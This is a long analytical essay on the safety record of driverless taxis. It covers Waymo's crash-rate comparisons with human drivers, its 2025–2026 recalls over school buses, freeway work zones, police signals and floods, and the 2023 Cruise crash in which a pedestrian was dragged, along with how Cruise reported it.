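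The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but it relies on mileage data from Waymo and crash descriptions written by the operators. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo employees on a checklist of good practice for such studies. None of this is a reason to dismiss the result, which Waymo could hardly have produced by choosing a flattering benchmark.

### Which crashes disappear

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted the company's crashes into eleven types. Waymo's current figures for the main types of injury crash are:

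| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes account for almost half of the total reduction. Driverless cars have an obvious advantage at intersections because they monitor every direction at once and don't deliberately run red lights. Conservative driving probably helps as well. A car that waits for a nine-second gap annoys the drivers behind it but is less likely to turn across the path of an oncoming car.

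*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, reached a similar result without using mileage. It compared the mix of crash types in operators' reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of all crashes for driverless cars, at 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. The ranges cover several ways of deciding which crashes a person would have reported.

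Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, and its labels matched NHTSA's coded crash type only 74% of the time. Checks suggest that these classification errors don't explain the single-vehicle result, though the result for turns is less certain. A lower share of crashes also doesn't prove a lower crash rate. But the pattern matches Waymo's, and the data include Cruise and other operators.

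The evidence on cyclists is weaker than Waymo's 86% reduction suggests. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Operators must report even trivial contacts with cyclists, which could inflate their crash counts. Waymo's newer figure is based on more crashes and is probably closer to the truth.

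### Does braking explain the rear-end crashes?

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but nearly half of Waymo's. They include both crashes in which the driverless car hits the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another vehicle hits it from behind.

Waymo's cars have long been good at avoiding collisions with the vehicle ahead. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists only one such collision, a simulated one in which another driver cut in and immediately braked. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars driven by people. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more.

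Waymo's newer totals suggest an even smaller benefit. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so vehicles in the human benchmark should have been struck in about half of their 169 crashes, or about 85. Jang found that driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, its cars struck another vehicle in about 10 and were struck in about 78. Chance could easily explain the difference between 78 and 85. The calculation mixes companies and years, but it suggests that nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

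Waymo's cars may get hit from behind about as often as anyone else's. That alone doesn't show that they brake badly, but a careful driver should be hit less often than average, because the average includes people who notice a stopped queue late and brake hard. Something seems to be cancelling that advantage. One possible cause is needless braking. Another is taxi work, since taxis often stop at the kerb and spend much of the day in city traffic. People may also be more willing to claim an injury when a large company owns the other car.

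Braking or stopping by automated cars does appear to have contributed to some crashes. Among 53 rear-end crashes involving all companies' automated cars, Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car likely or possibly the main contributor in seven. It was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53, so in at least four crashes, or about one in twelve of those in which it was in front, it may have been largely responsible for being hit from behind. Some of these crashes may have involved Cruise, which recalled its software over hard braking.

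The true share could be higher, because the companies wrote the descriptions. The location of the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model classified only 7 of them that way. People reading the same descriptions may also adopt the operator's view of events.

Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking and found none. In several other crash types, driverless cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven ones, but in rear-end crashes 52% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. This test is not very convincing, because a car that brakes abruptly may well still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it. The lower share of stationary cars is therefore at least as consistent with abrupt braking as with its absence.

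*Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis, covers 12 minor accidents from early tests in California. In most of those where the other driver was at fault, that driver seemed to have expected the automated car to behave differently. Twelve accidents prove little, but the idea that surprise contributed to them fits later experiments on how people react to cautious cars.

An operator could largely settle the question by publishing the car's speed and braking in the seconds before each rear-end crash, and what it was braking for. Reviewers could then count the crashes that began with the car braking for no reason. To tell whether that number was unusual, they would need the same measurements from human drivers on similar streets, ideally including taxi drivers.

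### What insurance claims add

The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers from the same zip codes. One study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the later study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

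Insurance claims are a valuable check because they don't depend on police reports or on a researcher's reading of a company's account. They also come closer to measuring responsibility, since people claim against the driver they blame. But this makes them a poor test of needless braking, because the driver behind is usually blamed for a rear-end crash. A fleet could have very few claims against it and still be rear-ended as often as other vehicles.

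### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety, since its employees wrote the main papers and helped with the insurance studies. The company replies that journals have peer-reviewed the method, and that anyone can download the mileage and crash data and repeat the calculation. Each crash is also listed with its NHTSA report number, and false reporting can bring heavy penalties. These safeguards are a good answer for the crash data. Outsiders are less able to check the mileage, although an error large enough to create an 82% reduction would be difficult to hide.

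A second objection is that an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a service "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The objection limits what the result means but is unlikely to reverse it, because good drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average to match Waymo's injury rate.

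Waymo also says that no public data would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover made a narrower comparison in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), using Uber's mileage from state records to calculate crash rates in San Francisco. They found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, and that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. The comparison is worth repeating with current data because it included only about a million driverless miles from Waymo.

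Newer cars have automatic emergency braking and protect people better, so Swiss Re made a second benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this benchmark. Both reductions are only two percentage points smaller than those measured against all cars, which suggests that newer cars are somewhat safer but that car age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

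Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures because nobody inside them can get hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang looked at crashes severe enough to injure someone, set off an airbag or lead to a tow. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless-car crashes and 66% of the human-driver crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

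Adjusting for empty cars removes much less than 42% of Waymo's overall advantage. In the IIHS sample, 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers aboard and 6 of the 31 with an empty car involved a known or possible injury. If the empty-car crashes had involved injuries as often as the others, the sample would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to Waymo's rate gives 0.93 injury crashes per million miles, which is 75% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Using Jang's percentages, the rate is about 72% below. Waymo also points out that its airbags work whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%.

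An empty taxi has no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit for people outside the car. But Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates its case, because at 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

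The comparison also excludes freeway driving by both humans and Waymo cars, so the 82% figure doesn't apply to freeways. Waymo started carrying passengers on them in 2025 but says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. A freeway crash rate also wouldn't have revealed the behaviour that led California to ban the cars from freeways, since Waymo says those construction-zone incidents caused no collisions.

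### What other operators publish

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for the others. The institute counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but had no mileage to divide them by. It wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for cars with and without a driver.

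Zoox reports some mileage to California, but its April to June filing covers only 197,000 miles. At the rate in Waymo's overall human benchmark, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one injury crash over that distance, so a quarter with no injury crashes would give almost no evidence of whether Zoox's cars are safer than human drivers.

Tesla has published crash rates for years, but they cover owners' cars with a person supervising, not its robotaxis, which have no supervising driver in most cities. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that without independent data, researchers have to rely on figures that manufacturers choose to release. The one million unsupervised miles Tesla claims are also too few to show that its robotaxis are safer than Waymo's benchmark for Austin. That benchmark implies about three injury crashes over that distance,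 and even zero wouldn't quite meet the usual 95% test for being better.

Baidu publishes a much larger distance, but its total combines driving with and without safety operators. NHTSA's crash files don't cover China, so outsiders also lack a matching crash count. Waymo's good record is therefore not evidence about its competitors. The strongest evidence in their favor is Jang's finding that driverless cars from companies other than Waymo were also rarely the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes, but most of those cars belonged to Cruise, which no longer exists.

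### Why deaths are harder to compare

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate were that high, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rate × n). To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, this chance has to fall to 5%:

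n = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to this figure, but the figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Even with no deaths, meeting the requirement would show only that the cars were no worse than average, not how much better they were.

The national rate also fits city streets poorly, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's method counts crashed vehicles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles of city driving, excluding freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six over Waymo's distance. A total of zero or one would be significantly lower, but two would not. The conclusion could therefore depend on a single crash, perhaps one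 in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash among the reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo's later data include deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category and don't list them separately. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they are predictions. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't show how large it would be.

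### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child outside a Santa Monica school, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an inquiry into the cause.

Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. Allowing for chance, that is between 84% and 97% fewer. But these figures cover all pedestrians at all hours, and children near schools are a small part of the total. Suppose that 5 of the 93 expected crashes would have happened near schools, and that Waymo had only one there. The 95% interval around that one crash runs from almost zero to 5.6, compared with the 5 expected of human drivers, so Waymo's cars could be far safer than human drivers there or slightly less safe.

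The average also can't show whether 17 mph, the car's speed before it braked, was sensible. Waymo's claim that a human driver would have hit the child harder presumably starts from the moment the child came into view, so it is about reactions. The accident reconstructionist Debes objected to the car's speed before that moment, which could have been too high even if the car reacted faster than any person could. To judge the speed, the investigators need to know what the car could see, how busy the pavement was and how fast careful drivers pass the school at that hour.

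## Where the deployed cars did what testing had not predicted

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over cars that passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes, entered floodwater or moved off against a police officer's signal. Only one followed a collision with another vehicle. The law requires Waymo to write the filings itself, so they give its own explanation of each fault. The filings on the buses, the floods and the first freeway fault don't describe the tests the software had passed, so outsiders have to work out from the failures what those tests missed.

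### School buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers in both directions must usually stop until the arm folds back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, facing the right-hand side of a bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, steered around the front of the bus near the children, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

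NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had one incident on file but thought earlier ones were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News, so it could detect incidents that a district without cameras could easily have missed. It documented 19 violations that autumn, and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

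Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between an existing feature and a software update. The feature moves cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

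Both parts may well have passed their own tests. To expose the fault, a test had to combine the new prediction method with a bus that stood still long enough for the car to seem to be in its way. This may have been harder because American schools close for much of the summer, so Waymo's cars would have met few loading buses in the weeks before the release. Engineers could have filled the gap with recordings from the previous school year, if they reran enough of them with the new software.

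Waymo's engineers noticed that violations were rising and found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company sent out new software that no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

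Twelve citations in about eight and a half weeks, at two million miles a week, is about one per 1.4 million miles. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, so by this rough measure the fault was about as common as injury crashes. It was probably more common, because a car is cited only when a camera or a police officer catches the fault.

Austin's school district reported five violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) counts at least three Austin violations after Waymo had installed it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, it complained that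 the updates were "clearly not working as intended". By 23 January 2026 the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation.

### The remote agent who answered "No"

One of the later violations shows why the November fix could not be enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two lanes each way. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

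A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, as did the driver behind it. Nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the car, and asking for help made the outcome worse. The November update changed how the software weighed waiting against clearing the road, but this time the car moved because the agent gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could make the car wait until its own sensors show that the arm has folded back, whatever the agent answers. The car would then wait longer whenever its sensors wrongly detect an extended arm, and those are the cases in which a human answer is most useful.

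Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, which supports Waymo's argument that people do this often. But that doesn't explain why Waymo's own fix was incomplete.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the known incidents came after the remedy date. The Austin district had 14 violations before the five in November, so a majority after the remedy would require at least 15 later ones, but the district had reported only nine by late January. This suggests that NHTSA knows of incidents beyond the published counts, unless it excludes some of the early violations.

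The recall also defined the fault narrowly, as a car that stops or starts to stop for a bus and then sets off too soon. NHTSA's earlier request for information had asked about passing a bus at any point in the process, including when the stop arm has only begun to extend. A car without the recalled fault can therefore still pass a bus illegally at another point in the process.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Later changes may have succeeded where the first did not. But the period includes the summer holiday, and the record would be more convincing if it included how many loading school buses the cars had met.

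### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driving passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars entered closed lanes the following spring, and again in autumn after a recall. The spring dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the autumn dates come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

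| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between cones |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches the fleet, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
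| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight more incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents follow |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 18 November | Waymo suspends freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so the company could in principle have known about them and routed its cars elsewhere. Its first response was mainly to improve its awareness of closures and how it handled them. This approach helps only when the information is complete and reaches the car in time. In the Bay Area a month later, seven cars came upon cones in the road and drove between them.

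Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

A penalty set too low and a failure to recognise a closed lane need separate repairs. Suppose a planner gives a path between cones a penalty of 40 and a path past debris in the open lane a penalty of 60. It will choose the path between the cones. Engineers can fix that by raising the first penalty to 100, but the penalty applies only if the software recognises that the cones close the lane. If it registers them as a row of small objects with drivable gaps between them, the path gets almost no penalty, however high the setting.

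Because the cars share their software, they can all misread the same cones until somebody notices or the layout changes. People in a work zone may face several of these cars in one night.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that the zone had signs and lights, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

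The June update covered much of what Slade described. It helped the cars recognize work zones better, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. It also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones and let remote staff do more to help.

### Why the freeway fix did not last

None of the incidents that Waymo has dated fell between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October, which is weak evidence that the fix worked for a while. In the first six months of freeway service, the 13 known entries fell on only three days. If such days came at random about once every two months, the cars would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting through those 14 weeks without one, even if the fix did nothing.

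Engineers learn little more from seven cars that fail at the same cones than from one. Counting each car separately would therefore make the fix look much better than it was, with thirteen entries in six months followed by none in the next three.

Waymo described the autumn fault more broadly than the spring one. The June recall concerned construction zones, while the November recall concerned closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Police can close a lane after a crash where there is no construction, so better recognition of construction zones wouldn't cover every closure. But that gap can't fully explain the later fault, because the California DMV cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, which the June remedy was supposed to handle.

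More driving could also have raised the number of incidents. The recalled fleet grew from 3,871 to 4,488 vehicles, though the second figure includes a newer generation of cars. Freeway service reached Miami in May and Austin in September. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage by month, so outsiders can't tell whether incidents per mile rose or fell between spring and autumn.

The DMV called the entries "recurring incursions" that posed an imminent hazard to construction workers, and noted that the latest ones came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo replied that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions and that its surface-street service was still running safely. It said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

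To return, Waymo has to satisfy the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. As of 30 November the recall had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways. This restriction prevents further entries, but it also sends longer trips through more junctions and past more pedestrians, so its effect on total risk is harder to judge.

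### Police directing traffic

In the DMV's second example, from early November, California Highway Patrol cars were creating a traffic break, without cones, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, officers drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while others clear debris or deal with a crash. A Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

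Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. When he encountered one, he slowed down anyway, because an officer swerving in front of him with lights flashing clearly didn't want him to pass. Software without that general understanding may treat the police car as a slow vehicle with room to pass. In most tests involving a slow vehicle, passing would be correct, and a car that stayed behind would be marked down for impeding traffic.

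Hogan thinks a collision would have been unlikely, since Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. But the people working ahead of a traffic break are relying on an empty road and have no reason to expect a car that gets past the police.

Waymo's second November recall, 26E087, was for a different problem with police instructions. According to the filing, as reported in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer directing traffic at a junction on 8 May 2026 signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

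The car interpreted the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. The car would have scored perfectly in a test that kept the officer in plain sight. To catch the error, the tester had to block the car's view of the officer for a few seconds and then add another vehicle on a collision course.

If the officer walks away and the traffic lights take over, a car that keeps obeying a remembered instruction to stop will never leave. The software must distinguish a hidden officer from one who has gone. A time limit alone is not enough, because a long lorry in slow traffic can block the car's view of the officer for longer than other drivers would tolerate waiting.

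Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in the paperwork to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control. The subject is difficult enough to justify some delay, but throughout those months the cars kept coming to junctions where police were directing traffic.

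### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, where the water was too deep to drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected that the water might be too deep but responded wrongly, slowing the car and driving on.

Waymo doesn't explain why its software slowed the car instead of stopping it. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous too. Suppose the cars meet 1,000 harmless stretches of standing water for every impassable one, and the software wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 20 puddles for each flood it correctly identified. Stopping every time would leave the car standing in fast traffic for no reason 20 times out of 21, whereas slowing down would be the wrong response only to the flood.

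If that is roughly what happened, a stricter rule would replace one hazard with another. To improve safety, the car would need to judge the water's depth better or have a safe place to turn off before reaching it.

Waymo acted faster here than in any of the other cases. That same day, it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving in conditions where they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that the company still had to supply a final remedy.

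Despite these limits, Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas. The recall concerned faster roads, so it may not have covered some of these cases. Limits based on weather also depend on knowing where water will collect, which a blocked drain can change. During the San Francisco storm in November, several cars stalled on flooded streets even though Waymo had suspended service.

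### What the tests could not reproduce

A test fleet is unlikely to encounter very rare situations. If a fault appeared once in five million miles, the chance of seeing it would be 0.5% in California's usual 25,000 test miles for a new type of road, and 18% in a million miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's was by February 2026, would encounter it about every nine days.

That weekly distance had doubled since NHTSA opened its school bus investigation four months earlier, so software with the same rate of faults per mile would have produced twice as many incidents per week. The public would reasonably think the cars were getting worse, even though the increase came only from more driving.

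Engineers can simulate a rare event thousands of times to make up for a lack of test miles, but only if someone has thought of the event first. The crash at the police-directed junction combined an officer, a hand signal, a blocked view and a hidden vehicle, all of them familiar to any driver. Ten such elements with five variants each make almost ten million combinations. Engineers can test only a small sample of these, and the gap Waymo found in its own scenario library in 2022 gives some idea of how much even a careful team leaves out.

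The people in a simulation also make only the mistakes that engineers build into them. In a school bus test where the simulated agent always answers correctly, the software would wait for the bus and pass the test. The January failure appears only if the simulated agent sometimes answers incorrectly, and engineers need data on real agents to know how often that should happen.

Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. A car that drives through an empty work zone hits nothing, so it passes a test that counts collisions. A test of traffic rules would catch the error if the engineers had marked the simulated lane as closed. Waymo's release criteria include both kinds of test. But a real closure has no such label, and the car has to infer it from cones and signs that contractors set out differently every night.

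Of these faults, only the one involving school buses clearly came from a change to software that had previously behaved well. Repeating old tests on each release can help a great deal with that kind of fault, as long as the tests let the car wait at the bus for as long as a real stop lasts. The traffic break is harder to address because the software must work out from an unfamiliar manoeuvre what police want drivers to do, and adding more test scenarios will only partly help with that.

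### Why the crash rate did not change

Waymo has given dates for 24 entries into closed freeway lanes, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn, and reports no collisions in them. This is only weak evidence that its cars can usually avoid hitting things even where they shouldn't be. Even if every entry were an independent trial, 24 without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per entry. At a risk of 1%, there would have been a 21% chance of at least one collision.

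Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but its comparison leaves out freeways. It would therefore not have included such a collision, even if the car had killed a road worker in a closed freeway lane.

In the school bus filing, Waymo argued that the sensors and software that detect and avoid people "remained fully functional" as its cars passed the buses. That is a fair point about children the car could see, but the law makes drivers stop mainly because a child hidden by the bus may step out in front of them. At 20 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 9.5 metres to stop. If the child appears five metres ahead, good sensors will reduce the speed of the impact but won't prevent the collision.

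Waymo's broader reply to the November recalls was that its technology outperforms human benchmarks and greatly reduces injury crashes. The crash data support that. The recalls don't contradict it, because a car can be much less likely than a person to hit anyone on an ordinary street and still be worse at recognising a closed lane. Comparing the rates at which Waymo's cars and human drivers commit violations per school bus or closed lane encountered would show whether the cars are worse. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the school bus recall, but the company left those figures out of the filing.

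## What vehicle engineering cannot assure by itself

Before Waymo wrote new software to stop its cars illegally passing school buses, somebody had to notice the violations, and managers had to decide whether the cars should keep driving near schools until the fix was ready. One school of thought holds that a well-engineered car is only part of a safe service, because every fleet will meet situations that its designers did not foresee. What happens then depends on how quickly information spreads within the company, who can stop the service, what the regulator learns, and whether firefighters and road crews can deal with the cars. The best-documented test of this argument is the crash that ended Cruise's service in San Francisco.

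### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Neither covers the company's wider safety practices, which Koopman (2024) tries to cover using the same material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

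At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Fifth and Market Streets. On the far side of the junction, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. Cruise's software had been tracking her for half a minute. It predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

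She cleared that lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, in front of the Nissan. The software now predicted paths for her and the Nissan that would lead to a collision. But it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, and the Cruise car kept accelerating. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for more than a second, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

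The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its software had sent the first braking command only a quarter of a second before impact. By then it was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian and was reacting to an unidentified object in the road.

Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with the published figures, though Cruise redacted parts of the analysis. The car covered about 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. If it had started braking at 5 m/s² half a second after the Nissan hit her, it would have stopped in about 10 metres. A human driver might well have failed to stop in time, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. If the car had not braked before she landed, about 6.5 metres ahead, it would have had to brake at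 5 m/s² immediately, or at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, to avoid her. Koopman thinks it could still have missed her, but narrowly.

The car then made her injuries worse. It stopped on top of her for less than a tenth of a second. To work out which part of the car had hit her, the software used her last tracked position. She had been so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side impact it was programmed to get out of traffic by stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in the map caused the software to reject the spot.

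So the car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, and stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software wrongly classified as a fault in the car. One of the cameras had her legs in view the whole time. Exponent found no failed part and no software fault that could have contributed. It accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

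Koopman speculates that criticism of stranded cars encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road so quickly. If so, pressure to stop blocking traffic contributed to the injury. He recommends that cars wait briefly for a remote agent after any collision, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that this would have prevented the dragging. A similar check jammed San Francisco's streets during the 2025 power cut, when hundreds of cars needed an answer at once. Collisions are rare and seldom happen in batches, so waiting after them would disrupt traffic much less. Waymo's cars still pull over after a collision without waiting for an agent, which is safe only if the software can rule out that someone is underneath the car.

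### What Cruise told the authorities

Remote agents in Arizona had video and sound from the car within five seconds. According to notes of later interviews, one saw the woman on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never settled exactly what the agents saw. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called 911, but a bystander did. When emergency crews arrived, they spoke to the agents through the car and asked them to keep it still.

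The contractors' information was slow to reach the people in charge. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise rated it as minor. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but one employee said staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Senior managers concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed their car without mentioning the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had probably dragged the woman, and told colleagues. More than 100 employees had heard this by the time the company met officials later that morning.

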